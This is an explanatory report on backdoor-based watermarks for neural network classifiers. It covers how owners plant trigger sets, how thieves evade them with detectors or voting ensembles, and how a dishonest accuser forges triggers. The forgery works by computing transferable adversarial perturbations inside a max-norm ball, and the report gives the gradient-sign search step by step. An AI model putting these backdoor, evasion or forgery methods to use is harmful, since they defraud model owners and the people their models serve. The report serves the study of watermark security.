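# Can watermark trigger inputs stay indistinguishable from ordinary data when attackers perturb them within a norm ball?

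## What are trigger inputs, and why should they look like ordinary data?

A watermark for a neural network is a hidden property that an owner puts into a model to recognise copies of it later. Owners want one because a good model is expensive to train but easy to copy. An employee can leak the file, a customer can resell it, and an outsider can query the model many times and train an imitation on the answers. The earliest watermarks were stored in a model's internal parameters, so checking for one requires access to those parameters. A thief who runs a stolen model as an online service doesn't give this access, because the service only takes inputs and returns answers.

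To watermark a model with trigger inputs, its owner picks a small set of secret inputs, assigns each one a label that an ordinary model would be unlikely to give, and trains the model to give that label. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. The secret inputs and their labels are called the trigger set. To test a suspicious service, the owner sends it the secret inputs and counts how often it returns the assigned labels. Using a trigger set is still the common way to watermark classifiers through their query interface, according to *On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024).

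When an attacker uses the same technique, it is called a backdoor, a planted wrong response to an input that the attacker controls. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built a watermark from a backdoor and gave it a cryptographic form. The watermark works because large networks have far more parameters than their task requires, so they can memorise a hundred unusual images with almost no loss of performance on other inputs.

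### One dispute from start to finish

The names for the parties come from *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The accuser claims ownership of a model that the suspect holds. The judge decides whether that model was derived from the accuser's own model, called the source model, or is independent. An independent model is one trained for the same task without using the source model.

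Suppose the accuser sells a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, and marks it during training as Adi and colleagues did. They used 100 abstract images as triggers, assigned each a random class (one was labeled "automobile"), and included two triggers in every training batch. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model marked this way from the start of training classified 93.81% of ordinary test images correctly, against 93.42% for an unmarked model. The marked model gave the assigned label for every trigger, while the unmarked model did so for 7%, roughly what guessing among ten classes would produce.

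Before releasing the model, the accuser makes a timestamped commitment. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the contents until the sender opens it, and the sender cannot change them after sealing it. The accuser feeds the secret and a random string into a function and publishes the resulting code on a dated public board such as a blockchain. To open the commitment later, the accuser reveals the secret and the string, and anyone can check that they match the code. Adi and colleagues commit to the trigger inputs and labels, and Liu and colleagues add the source model and the accuser's identity. The date matters because an accuser could otherwise obtain someone else's model, look for inputs on which it errs, and present them as an old secret. Most published schemes do not mention a timestamp, and some do not mention commitments. Liu and colleagues included both in their general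 description to study fraud under the conditions that make it hardest.

Some months later a rival service appears, and the accuser goes to the judge. The judge opens the commitment, checks that it is valid and older than any commitment the suspect has made, and runs the trigger set through both models. The source model has to give the assigned labels itself. For the suspect's model the judge needs only the public interface, and the suspect need not know that a test is under way. The quantity that counts is the trigger accuracy, which Liu and colleagues call MORacc, after "model ownership resolution":

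trigger accuracy of F = (1/n) × Σ v(F(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of triggers, xᵢ is the i-th trigger, and yᵢ is its assigned label. The function v equals 1 when the model F outputs yᵢ for xᵢ and yᵢ is not the true class of xᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

A trigger set might contain ten abstract images. The source model gives all ten assigned labels, so its trigger accuracy is 100%. The suspect has trained the stolen copy a little further on new data, and it now gives only eight of the assigned labels, so it scores 80%. An independent model from a third company matches one label by chance and scores 10%. If the judge treats any model that scores above 50% as derived, the stolen copy counts as derived and the third company's model does not.

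That 50% is the decision threshold. The judge has to set it before any claim arrives, using a source model and trigger set that the judge creates. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The judge can train several independent models and take the highest trigger accuracy among them. This gives a low threshold, which nearly every stolen copy exceeds, but an independent model may also exceed it by chance. The judge can instead make several copies of the source model and take their lowest trigger accuracy, but a thief who modifies a stolen copy may then bring it below the threshold. The third way is to average over both groups, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in realistic use.

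A high score is strong evidence against a suspect model because an independent model is very unlikely to get one by coincidence. If an independent model's answers are as good as random with respect to the assigned labels, it matches six or more out of ten about once in 7,000 tries. Adi and colleagues use the same reasoning to work out how many triggers an owner needs. The argument depends heavily on that condition. An honest accuser meets it by drawing the labels at random, but the judge cannot tell from the count whether the accuser did so.

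### The trouble with conspicuous triggers

Abstract images look nothing like the photographs that customers send to an image classifier, and other early triggers were just as easy to spot. Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a watermarking scheme in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, and four of them also patented it for IBM. The patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), lists three options for triggers: meaningful content added to training images, images from a class unrelated to the task, or a preset pattern of noise.

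A thief can exploit this with an evasion attack, which puts a detector in front of the stolen model and returns a random class whenever a query looks like a trigger. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, built such detectors with little extra work by reusing the stolen model's own layers to extract features. The detectors told abstract images from ordinary photographs with 93 to 96% accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 triggers on a ten-class task. The ten it misses return their assigned labels, and about nine of the other 90 do so by chance, so the trigger accuracy the owner can show in a dispute drops from 100% to 19%.

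*How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested the attack on several earlier schemes. It assumed a thief who had a tenth of the training data and could produce example triggers by following each published method. Detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary input, where 0.5 is chance. A small three-layer detector scored above 0.94, and one built on the layers of a larger image network reached 0.98.

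A thief who does not know the scheme will find triggers harder to detect, though how much harder varies a good deal. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on ordinary images only, and flagged any query that came back badly distorted. They tested equal numbers of triggers and ordinary images, so guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies on two datasets were as follows.

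| Kind of trigger | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Added content | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Preset noise | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Unrelated images | 98.3% | 49.7% |
| Abstract images | 99.5% | 67.5% |

An image that looks out of place to a person can still pass a particular filter, as the unrelated images did on CIFAR-10. The thief also has to keep paying customers satisfied, since every ordinary query the filter flags by mistake gets a random answer. Lee and colleagues capped such mistakes at 0.1% of the images they used to train the autoencoders.

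Triggers that look ordinary might weaken this attack, but they would not prevent every form of evasion. Hitaj and Mancini also had several models, stolen from different owners, vote on each answer. With three models, each owner recovered only 34% of the assigned labels on average. This attack uses no detector, and disguising the triggers would probably not help against it, because the other models would agree on the true class and outvote the one trained on the trigger.

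The second danger is that a fraud could claim someone else's model. Li and colleagues took a model whose triggers carried the word "TEST" as a logo and stamped the same logo on fresh images. The model gave the assigned label to more than 91% of them. Anyone who has seen one such trigger, perhaps by intercepting a query on the network, can therefore make as many as a claim requires. Abstract images have no common pattern to copy, but Li and colleagues argue that a fraud could still generate another working set with a script or a search algorithm, because there are so many possible abstract images.

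A timestamped commitment largely defeats this kind of copying. A fraudster needs the finished model, or at least one of its triggers, so an owner who committed before release will have the earlier date. The commitment protects much less against a false claim, in which an accuser successfully claims a model that the suspect built independently, because the accuser's commitment may well be older than that model. To make such a claim, the accuser must prepare a trigger set in advance on which models that do not yet exist will make the assigned mistakes.

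### Closeness as a rule

Conspicuous triggers invite both filtering and copying, so the natural remedy is to make triggers look like ordinary data. Li and colleagues did this with a method they call a blind watermark, in which a trained network turns ordinary photographs into triggers that people can hardly tell from the originals. A fraud has no logo to copy, but how well a thief can filter out the triggers depends on the detector. The detectors that Li and colleagues trained reached an AUC of only 0.5 to 0.65, while the autoencoders of Lee and colleagues distinguished such triggers from ordinary images with about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95% on MNIST.

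"Hardly tell" needs a measure before a judge can enforce it. Li and colleagues ask that triggers follow nearly the same distribution as the originals and set no limit per pixel. Liu and colleagues turn the requirement into a distance: each trigger must lie within a small norm ball around an original sample. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, one per pixel and colour. The max-norm distance between two images is the largest difference at any single position in the list, and the ball of radius ε around an original x contains every image x′ for which

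maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

In their experiments ε is 16, so a value of 120 can move to anything between 104 and 136, and a value of 250 to anything between 234 and 255, the top of the scale. A shift of 16 is about 6% of the full range, and the content of the picture stays easy to recognise. The rule doesn't limit how many values change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to 33 values inside the ball. The ball therefore contains an enormous number of images, all close to the original.

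Some of them will fool a classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimisation, so that a model misclassifies it. In the setting here it is an original x plus a change r, with no entry of r larger than ε, such that

F(x + r) = y′, where y′ is not the true class of x

An honest owner keeps the triggers fixed and adjusts the model until it gives the assigned labels, while the maker of an adversarial example adjusts the input without changing the model. In both cases, the model gives a wrong label that somebody chose or knew beforehand, and the source model's trigger accuracy is high.

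On its own this would not harm a suspect, because the accuser cannot optimise against a model that does not exist yet. The harm comes from transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to fool others. For a second model G, trained separately, it means that

G(x + r) = y′

even though the search for r used only F. A false claim needs this stronger form, in which G makes the same mistake as F and not merely some mistake.

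Adi and colleagues raised transferability as a doubt about another watermark, which drew its triggers from adversarial examples. They remarked that nobody knew under what conditions such examples transfer from one model to another. They also offered a proof that an accuser cannot prepare a trigger set in advance and use it to claim models the accuser has never seen. For inputs with no true class, such as abstract images, the proof assumes that a model's answers are random. For inputs with a true class, it assumes that the model is almost always right. But accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, and an accuser can choose exceptional ones, such as transferable adversarial examples.

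The distance limit should in principle constrain everyone who submits a trigger set. It pushes an honest owner towards triggers that a thief may find harder to filter out, and it bars a false accuser from using crude patterns or arbitrary images. But a false accuser who optimises inputs makes only small changes anyway, and may lose very little by staying inside the ball. The rest of this report is about whether the limit stops such accusers at all or only makes their triggers look more legitimate.

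## How can a watermark make its trigger inputs resemble the originals?

The blind watermark of Li and colleagues relies on training instead of a distance limit to make its triggers resemble the originals. The owner trains several networks together, and how close the triggers get to the originals depends on how that training turns out. Liu and colleagues applied the norm ball to this scheme four years later.

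### Hiding a logo in a photograph

An encoder, a small neural network, takes an ordinary photograph and the owner's logo and outputs the trigger, a new photograph of the same size. People cannot see the logo in the trigger because the encoder spreads it over the whole picture as faint distortions. The scheme never extracts the logo from the trigger. Li and colleagues tie the watermark to its owner only by arguing that a logo not used in training would not produce working triggers. They passed 1% of the training images (500 photographs for CIFAR-10) through the encoder and gave each a random label.

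Two more networks train alongside the encoder: the classifier that the owner wants to protect, and a discriminator. The discriminator receives either an ordinary photograph or a trigger and estimates the probability that it is ordinary. The encoder's training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

encoder loss = 3E + 5S + 0.1D + 0.01A

E is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the trigger and the original. S measures how far their structural similarity falls short of 1, the value for identical images. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, so it detects damage to shapes that squared error can miss. D is −log d, where d is the discriminator's estimated probability that the trigger is ordinary. A is −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for the assigned label.

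D and A are on the same scale, so their weights are comparable. Raising the discriminator's estimate from 10% to 90% lowers the encoder's loss by 0.22, while the same rise in the probability of the assigned label lowers it by only 0.022.

In each round of training, the discriminator first learns from a batch of 20 photographs and their 20 triggers. The encoder then updates its weights to lower its loss. Finally, the classifier trains on the 20 triggers with their assigned labels, mixed with 100 ordinary images with their true labels. As the encoder hides the distortion better, the discriminator has to detect fainter traces of it, and its estimates then give the encoder a more exact target.

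The distortion must be small but not zero, because a classifier gives identical inputs the same label. If the encoder reproduced a photograph of a ship exactly, the classifier could not label the photograph "ship" and the trigger "airplane". Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a smaller difference protects better against evasion but makes the watermark harder to learn.

The marked classifier has to separate triggers from their originals to label them differently, and a thief who steals the classifier also gets that ability. The discriminator is a much weaker network, with two small fully connected layers before its output. A trigger can therefore pass the discriminator and still differ from the original in a way that the stolen model clearly detects.

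The label penalty, A, also makes what an honest owner does more like making an adversarial example, because the owner adjusts the inputs as well as the model towards a wrong answer, though the penalty has a very small weight.

### What the original tests covered

Li and colleagues marked fifteen networks, three on MNIST and twelve on CIFAR-10. The marked models gave the assigned label for more than 90% of the triggers, and in the best case for all of them. Their accuracy on ordinary data fell by well under one percentage point on average. Unmarked models gave the assigned label for 9 to 13% of the triggers, about the rate of guessing among ten classes. So the label penalty, at its small weight, did not make the triggers mislead unmarked models.

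The evasion test used two detectors trained on triggers that a thief could make by the published method. Both detectors had easily separated older kinds of trigger from ordinary images. Against the blind watermark, the detector with three fully connected layers had an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level. The other, built on the early layers of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, reached 0.65. That gives a thief a small advantage on a single query, although it can add up over many.

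The result of 0.5 is weak evidence because the small detector is the same type of network as the discriminator, so the encoder had already trained against a very similar network. ResNet-18's convolutional layers, which compare neighbouring pixels, detected a difference that the fully connected layers had missed. Li and colleagues do not say whether the thief's practice triggers came from the owner's encoder or from one the thief had trained. Lee and colleagues' autoencoders, trained only on ordinary images, separated blind-watermark triggers from ordinary images far better than one would expect from the 0.65.

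Two further tests dealt with forgery. In one, a forger who has intercepted some triggers and their originals subtracts each original from its trigger to recover the distortion. This works for a stamped logo because the same logo can go on any picture. The encoder's distortion is different for every photograph and follows its texture, so Li and colleagues conclude that a forger cannot reuse it on a new photograph.

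In the other test, the fraudster knows the whole training procedure and trains an encoder from scratch. Li and colleagues marked the same small network, MobileNetV2, five times with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed. They then tested each encoder's triggers on all five models. The triggers worked on the model trained with the same encoder and mostly failed on the other four, which Li and colleagues attribute to the random starting point of training. But the highest score on another encoder's model was 68%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. That score would fail if the judge required close to 100%, as Li and colleagues suggest, but would pass if the threshold were 50%.

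In both tests, the fraud imitates the owner by copying the distortion or rebuilding the encoder. Liu and colleagues pointed out that a fraud needs to do neither. The judge sees the triggers, the labels and the models' answers, but cannot tell whether an encoder produced the triggers. A dishonest accuser can therefore take ordinary photographs, pick wrong labels, and adjust the pixel values directly until the accuser's own model gives those labels. This is like dropping the logo and discriminator terms from the encoder's loss and putting most of the weight on the label penalty. The five-encoder test cannot rule out this attack, because all its triggers came from encoders with a label weight of 0.01.

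### From average error to a norm ball

Squared error and structural similarity are both averages over an image, so they penalise a large change in one place but still allow it if the rest of the picture stays close to the original. Changing one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 200 raises the mean squared error by about 13, as does changing every number by 3.6. A max-norm ball with ε = 16 excludes the first image, which is at distance 200 from the original, but includes the second, which is at distance 3.6.

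Measurements by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ComMark*, give an idea of how the encoder's triggers fare against such a limit. They report closeness as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a rescaled mean squared error in decibels, where higher means closer:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

If no value moves by more than 16, the mean squared error is at most 256 and the PSNR is at least 24.0 decibels. The blind watermark's triggers averaged 36.7 decibels on CIFAR-10, a typical change of about 4 per value, 31.2 on traffic signs and 33.2 on faces. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, they averaged 23.9, so at least some of them must lie outside the ball, even though an honest owner made them by the published method. Li and colleagues never tuned their scheme for CIFAR-100. Better settings might bring the triggers closer to the originals, but the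 scheme doesn't guarantee it.

Liu and colleagues replaced the two averages and the discriminator with a requirement that each trigger image stay within a small distance of its original. They hold the forger to the same requirement, so forged triggers meet it as well as honest ones do. Their list of the judge's checks does not include this distance. A judge could easily measure it if the accuser hands over the originals, since that takes one subtraction per image and no access to the encoder. However, the distance requirement does not test whether triggers as a group differ from ordinary data, which only the discriminator did in the blind watermark.

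### Ordinary photographs with wrong labels

The blind watermark's triggers must differ from the originals because the classifier has to answer the two differently. If the owner accepts a wrong answer on the original, the original itself can be the trigger. Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, did this with 30 randomly chosen training images. They changed only the labels, so a particular photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat". Because the thief receives queries without labels, Namba and Sakuma call these triggers perfectly indistinguishable from training samples. The triggers are at distance zero from the originals, so they lie inside any norm ball around the originals.

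The thief also sees the stolen model's answers, which Namba and Sakuma used in their own attack on earlier schemes. Their thief passes each query through an autoencoder and checks how much the picture and the stolen model's answer change. On CIFAR-10, the change in the picture alone detected 55% of triggers with a grey "TEST" logo, while the two changes together detected 98%. The same check could detect a relabelled dog if the model calls it "cat" but calls its slightly blurred copy "dog". In their experiments, the attack did not defeat the relabelled triggers. With 20 queries, marked models always scored above unmarked ones on all four datasets. This measure is lenient, because a marked model can lose many of its assigned labels and still score higher than an unmarked one.

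A comparison of two later tests of margin-based watermarking, a 2023 scheme that also puts random labels on clean images, suggests that the model's answer does reveal relabelled triggers. Yang and colleagues used general anomaly detectors, and on CIFAR-10 one of these flagged 13.4% of the triggers and 13.4% of ordinary images, as expected if the two were indistinguishable. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a separate filter for each class. This cut trigger accuracy from about 100% to 75% on CIFAR-10, 63% on CIFAR-100 and 36% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 4 to 7 points. The filter probably worked better because it compares a query with other images of the class the model names, so a dog labelled as a cat is compared with cats.

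Relabelled triggers have a second problem, which is that they are easy to erase. The model must memorise each one as an exception among thousands of similar images with correct labels, and Namba and Sakuma found that pruning (deleting small weights) or a little retraining removed the exceptions at once. Their remedy is to rescale every weight θ in a layer before using it:

θ′ = θ × exp(T|θ|) / exp(T|θ_max|)

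Here θ_max is the weight with the largest absolute value in the layer, and T is 2. If that weight is 1, it stays at 1, while a weight of 0.5 counts as 0.18 and a weight of 0.1 as 0.017. The owner trains the model normally, then applies the rescaling and continues training with the triggers included. Only large weights can then have much influence on the answers, and pruning doesn't remove large weights. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 92.0%, compared with 91.3% without a watermark.

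The protection did poorly in independent tests. Lee and colleagues noted that the original evaluations of this scheme and of the blind watermark had each covered only two of six known attacks. When they fine-tuned the marked models on fresh data, trigger accuracy fell to 6% or less for the relabelled images on all five of their datasets, and to 20% or less for the blind watermark. Li and colleagues had reported only modest losses for the blind watermark. Some of the fine-tuned models also lost too much ordinary accuracy to be useful to a thief.

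### What it costs to use in-distribution triggers

Researchers call triggers in-distribution if they come from the same kind of data as the model's ordinary inputs. Abstract images are also easy to erase as triggers, though for a different reason than the fragility just described. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, prove that if triggers and ordinary inputs never overlap, some internal representation keeps everything the model needs for its task and nothing about the trigger labels. A thief who found it could remove the watermark without making the model worse at its task. The proof shows only that such a representation exists, so experiments are needed to find out whether thieves get near it in practice.

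On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues set the decision threshold so that 5% of independent models would exceed it, and counted how many stolen copies the watermark still identified.

| Trigger | Ordinary accuracy | Copies identified after fine-tuning | Copies identified after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 94.6% | – | – |
| Abstract images | 94.1% | 20% | 20% |
| Logos | 94.2% | 5% | 10% |
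| Task images with features tied to the target class | 91.5% | 60% | 80% |
| Two task images joined together | 76.9% | 100% | 100% |

The triggers made from the task's own images survived much better, and the models paid for it in accuracy. Hu and colleagues explain the price by a limit on how much a single label can carry. Let Ŷ be the predicted label, Y the true class, W the watermark label and C the number of classes. Then

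I(Ŷ; W | Y) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y)

where I(Ŷ; Y) is the information that the prediction gives about the true class, and the left side is what it can add about the watermark. With ten equally common classes, a label carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A classifier that is always right spends all 3.3 bits on the true class and has none left.

The bound is correct, but it means only that a model cannot give a trigger both its true label and an unrelated one. It doesn't imply that the model must get worse on other images. How much worse it gets seems to depend heavily on the training. For the scheme that joins two images, Hu and colleagues measured a loss of 17.7 points on CIFAR-10, whereas Yang and colleagues measured a loss of 0.9.

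In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used 250 rotated images from one class as triggers. When all of them received the same wrong label, ordinary accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.5%. When each received a random label, it fell only to 91.6%, but fine-tuning then cut the trigger accuracy from 92% to 16%. A drop of 11 points is about what a model would lose if it got one class in ten entirely wrong. Zhu and colleagues deliberately made a model mislabel a whole class by relabelling unmodified images of that class as another and training on them very often. Because the error covered the whole class, imitations of the model reproduced the watermark almost perfectly. On CIFAR-100 this lowered overall accuracy by only about 1%, so an owner who looked only at the average could easily overlook it.

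Trigger inputs described as "in-distribution" can also be conspicuous. A trigger made by joining two photographs contains ordinary material, but anyone can see the join, and its PSNR is lower than that of abstract images.

### Compressed photographs

Yang and colleagues chose JPEG compression because it affects the whole picture in a way that people overlook. Their method, ComMark, cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for fine patterns, and turns the result back into pixels. With a step of 20, a strength of 33 becomes 40 and a strength of 9 becomes 0, so faint detail disappears. The owner compresses a tenth of the training images, gives them all the same label, and trains the model on them together with noisy, cropped and otherwise altered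 images.

The following results are for CIFAR-10. The detector, an isolation forest, flags inputs that are easy to separate from the rest.

| Trigger | PSNR (decibels) | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 10.9 | 0% |
| Added noise | 23.7 | 13.3% |
| Visible logo | 26.5 | 12.1% |
| Blind watermark | 36.7 | 0% |
| Compressed images | 42.9 | 0% |
| Relabelled images | identical | 13.4% |

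Measured by PSNR, compressed images are closer to the originals than any other modified images. Their detection rate of 0%, which Yang and colleagues also take as a sign of covertness, is a poor guide to what a thief could notice, because the detector flagged none of the abstract images either. It flagged 13.4% of ordinary images, so a rate of zero itself differs from the ordinary rate. Given equal numbers of ordinary images and compressed triggers, a thief who classed every unflagged image as a trigger and every flagged one as ordinary would be right 57% of the time.

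ComMark is harder to erase than the blind watermark. In imitations of a CIFAR-10 model, ComMark's trigger accuracy was 85 to 99%, compared with 11 to 18% for the blind watermark. Some other results are less convincing. One imitation of a traffic-sign model gave every trigger its assigned label but classified only 4.7% of ordinary signs correctly, which is what one would expect if it gave nearly every image the same label.

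Forgery is a more serious concern, because anyone can compress an image. Freshly compressed images triggered the watermark more than 99% of the time, while other operations, such as blurring or conversion to the newer WEBP format, did so at most 19% of the time. Yang and colleagues regard this as proof that the watermark is unique, but it also means that a fraud who guesses the method can turn almost any photograph into a working trigger, much as with the "TEST" logo. Only the date of the owner's commitment would then settle the dispute. Ordinary customers also store pictures as JPEG files, so the watermark might respond to an innocent query if the file was saved at a similar quality setting and the service does not resize it.

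### Generated images with correct labels

Zhu and colleagues oppose mislabelled triggers because memorising wrong labels makes a model easier to attack. On Imagenette, an attack that changed 200 pixels fooled an unmarked model 2% of the time and models with various mislabelled triggers 12% to 83% of the time. They propose using correctly labelled triggers that are hard to classify, so that the owner's model learns to get them right while other models get them wrong.

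A diffusion model generates the images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step until a picture of a requested class emerges. Zhu and colleagues adjust the initial noise, then the picture at every step, and then the finished result, so that a classifier mislabels the picture. Because the process is still guided towards the requested class, a person should still recognise a dog as a dog. After the class-by-class filter, the marked models kept 92 to 94% of their trigger accuracy, compared with 1 to 79% for the mislabelled alternatives.

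These triggers have no originals on which to center a norm ball. They resemble ordinary data only in that they could plausibly have come from the same source. Liu and colleagues' trigger accuracy would also exclude them, because it counts only wrong answers.

Correct labels also make false ownership claims easier. Liu and colleagues noticed this in an older scheme that trains a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. A dishonest accuser can submit ordinary photographs with their true labels, and every competent model will classify them correctly. Zhu and colleagues partly guard against this by subtracting the accuracy on a set of control images that the marked model gets wrong, so easy photographs alone would not help the accuser. But an accuser who chooses both sets could pair easy photographs with controls that nearly every model misclassifies, such as transferable adversarial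 examples.

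## How can perturbation inside the ball produce triggers that work on independent models?

A dishonest accuser who wants to claim a model that nobody has trained yet needs photographs that future models will get wrong, and must know in advance which wrong answer they will give. Liu and colleagues showed how to make such photographs. Their forgery against the blind watermark keeps most of the honest procedure: the accuser trains a source model, builds a trigger set from ordinary photographs and commits to both with a timestamp. However, the forger alters the photographs to fit the model instead of training the model to fit them.

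### What the accuser knows

Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser knows nothing about the suspect's model, including its parameters and architecture, and cannot query it, because the accuser has to make the commitment before the model exists. They do assume that the accuser has data of the same kind as the suspect's training data. Such data is easy to get for a classifier of everyday objects, but it may be impossible to get for a model trained on rare or private data, and they did not test that case.

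The timestamp prevents the accuser from fitting the photographs to the suspect's model, so the accuser has to rely on transfer. It does not otherwise help the suspect, because it proves when the trigger set existed but not how the accuser made it.

### The search for a forged trigger

The accuser first trains extra models on the available data as stand-ins for the models that other people will train later. Liu and colleagues began with two for each dataset and added more until the triggers transferred well enough, ending with ten for CIFAR-10, eight for a ten-class selection from ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and two for a collection of celebrity faces.

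For each photograph x with true class y, the accuser then looks for an altered version x̂ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

𝓛(x̂, y) = L(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ β_F L(F(x̂), y)

F_A is the source model, and the sum on the right runs over the stand-in models F. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to class y. For a ship, L is 0.11 when the model gives the class "ship" a probability of 90%, and 4.6 when the probability is 1%. Each β_F is one divided by the number of stand-ins, so the source model has the same weight as all the stand-ins combined. The source model needs its own term because the judge will test it too.

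The search starts at the photograph and repeats one step 100 times:

x̂ ← Clip(x̂ + 0.03 × sign(∇𝓛))

The gradient ∇𝓛 contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the sum grows as that value increases. The step uses only the sign of each number, so all values move by the same amount, some up and some down. Clip then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a step of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 brightness levels, so a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit of 16 levels on the third step. Liu and colleagues chose 100 repetitions so that the finished triggers would lie at the edge of the ball.

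At the end, the accuser records the wrong class that the source model now gives as the assigned label. The blind watermark calls for random labels, but the judge cannot tell that these are not random. Other schemes require one particular label for all triggers. In that case, the accuser sets y to that label in the formula and moves against the gradient to make the sum small. Examples aimed at a chosen label usually transfer less well.

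Liu and colleagues' listing of the attack passes the photographs through an encoder before the search, although the forgery works without that step. An accuser who uses an encoder should clip the perturbed image to the ε-ball around the original photograph. Otherwise the encoder's distortion adds to the change that ε allows.

### The ball limits distance, not direction

Clipping is the only step that involves the norm ball, and it limits how far each value moves. The accuser can still choose the direction of the perturbation, which matters a lot in an image with thousands of values.

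Take a very simple classifier for CIFAR-10 images. It multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If the score is above zero it answers "ship", otherwise "airplane". The values run from 0 to 1, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain photograph of a ship has a score of 1.0. The accuser lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. (Assume that no value is too close to 0 or 1 to move.) One such change lowers the score by only 0.0006 when ε is 16/255, but all 3,072 changes work in the same direction:

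3,072 × 0.01 × 16/255 = 1.93

The score falls from 1.0 to −0.93, and the classifier now outputs "airplane". If the accuser had raised or lowered each value by coin flip, the changes would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.035. Both altered images are the same max-norm distance from the photograph.

Suppose somebody else trains a second classifier of the same form, which also gives the ship a score of 1.0. Its weights have the same sign as the source model's on 80% of the pixel values. The accuser's changes lower the new score on those values and raise it on the other 20%, which leaves 60% of the original effect. The score therefore falls by 1.16, which is enough to make the second classifier label the ship an airplane too. Whether the changes fool both classifiers depends on how well the signs agree and on the size of the ball.

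| ε | Classifier | Fall in score | Final score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Source model | 1.93 | −0.93 | Airplane |
| 16/255 | New model, 80% agreement | 1.16 | −0.16 | Airplane |
| 16/255 | New model, 70% agreement | 0.77 | 0.23 | Ship |
| 8/255 | Source model | 0.96 | 0.04 | Ship |
| 8/255 | New model, 80% agreement | 0.58 | 0.42 | Ship |

At 16/255, the signs have to agree on about 76% of the values for the perturbation to transfer. At 8/255, the perturbation fails even on the source model, so the trigger would not pass the judge's check of the accuser's own model. The smaller ball helps in this example only because the score started at 1.0. If the models had given the ship a score of 0.5, the perturbation would have flipped both models' predictions at 8/255.

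The example also shows why the accuser uses stand-in models. Suppose that any two classifiers agree on only 70% of the signs, because each follows a common pattern on about 82% of the values and departs from it at random on the rest. An accuser who trains eleven such classifiers, including the source model, can take a majority vote on the sign for each value. The vote recovers the common pattern almost perfectly, so it agrees with a new classifier on 81% of the values instead of 70%. The new classifier's score then falls by 1.20 instead of 0.77, which is enough to change its label for the ship. In exchange, the source model's score falls by about 1.22 instead of 1.93, which is still enough to change its label. These numbers do not carry over to Liu and colleagues' method on a real network, because their loss gives the source model more weight than an equal vote would and the network's gradient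 changes during the search.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned this averaging into a theorem. What an attacker would like to maximise is L_P, the average loss over all the models that training might produce. What the attacker can compute is L_E, the average over the N models actually at hand. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error as the amount by which the resulting example falls short of the best possible one in the ball, and prove that

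transferability error ≤ 2 × sup |L_P − L_E|

where sup stands for the largest gap over all inputs. The same kind of reasoning explains why a model trained on more photographs does better on new ones, except that here the models play the part of the photographs. The bound on the error shrinks roughly with 1/√N, provided that the models do not depend on each other too strongly. The theorem mostly treats the attacker's models and the target as draws from the same distribution, which is close to what Liu and colleagues assume about the accuser's data.

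To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks that differed in architecture, training transformations and regularisation, then used up to 18 of them at once to attack a separately trained ResNet-18. The success rate rose with the number of networks used on all three datasets, including CIFAR-10. But their loss grows whenever the target model assigns a lower probability to the true class, regardless of which class it predicts instead. A false claim succeeds only if the suspect's model outputs the assigned wrong label, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The untargeted version of Liu and colleagues' loss has the same limitation.

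### Why separately trained networks make the same mistakes

The linear example assumed that the two models' weights agree. In 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between real networks for a similar reason, because the perturbation lines up with weights that different models share. They worked with MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), another group found in 2017 that this explanation does not hold for models trained on ImageNet, though other researchers have since found that attacks on similar architectures produce similar perturbations. Weight alignment is therefore at most part of the explanation.

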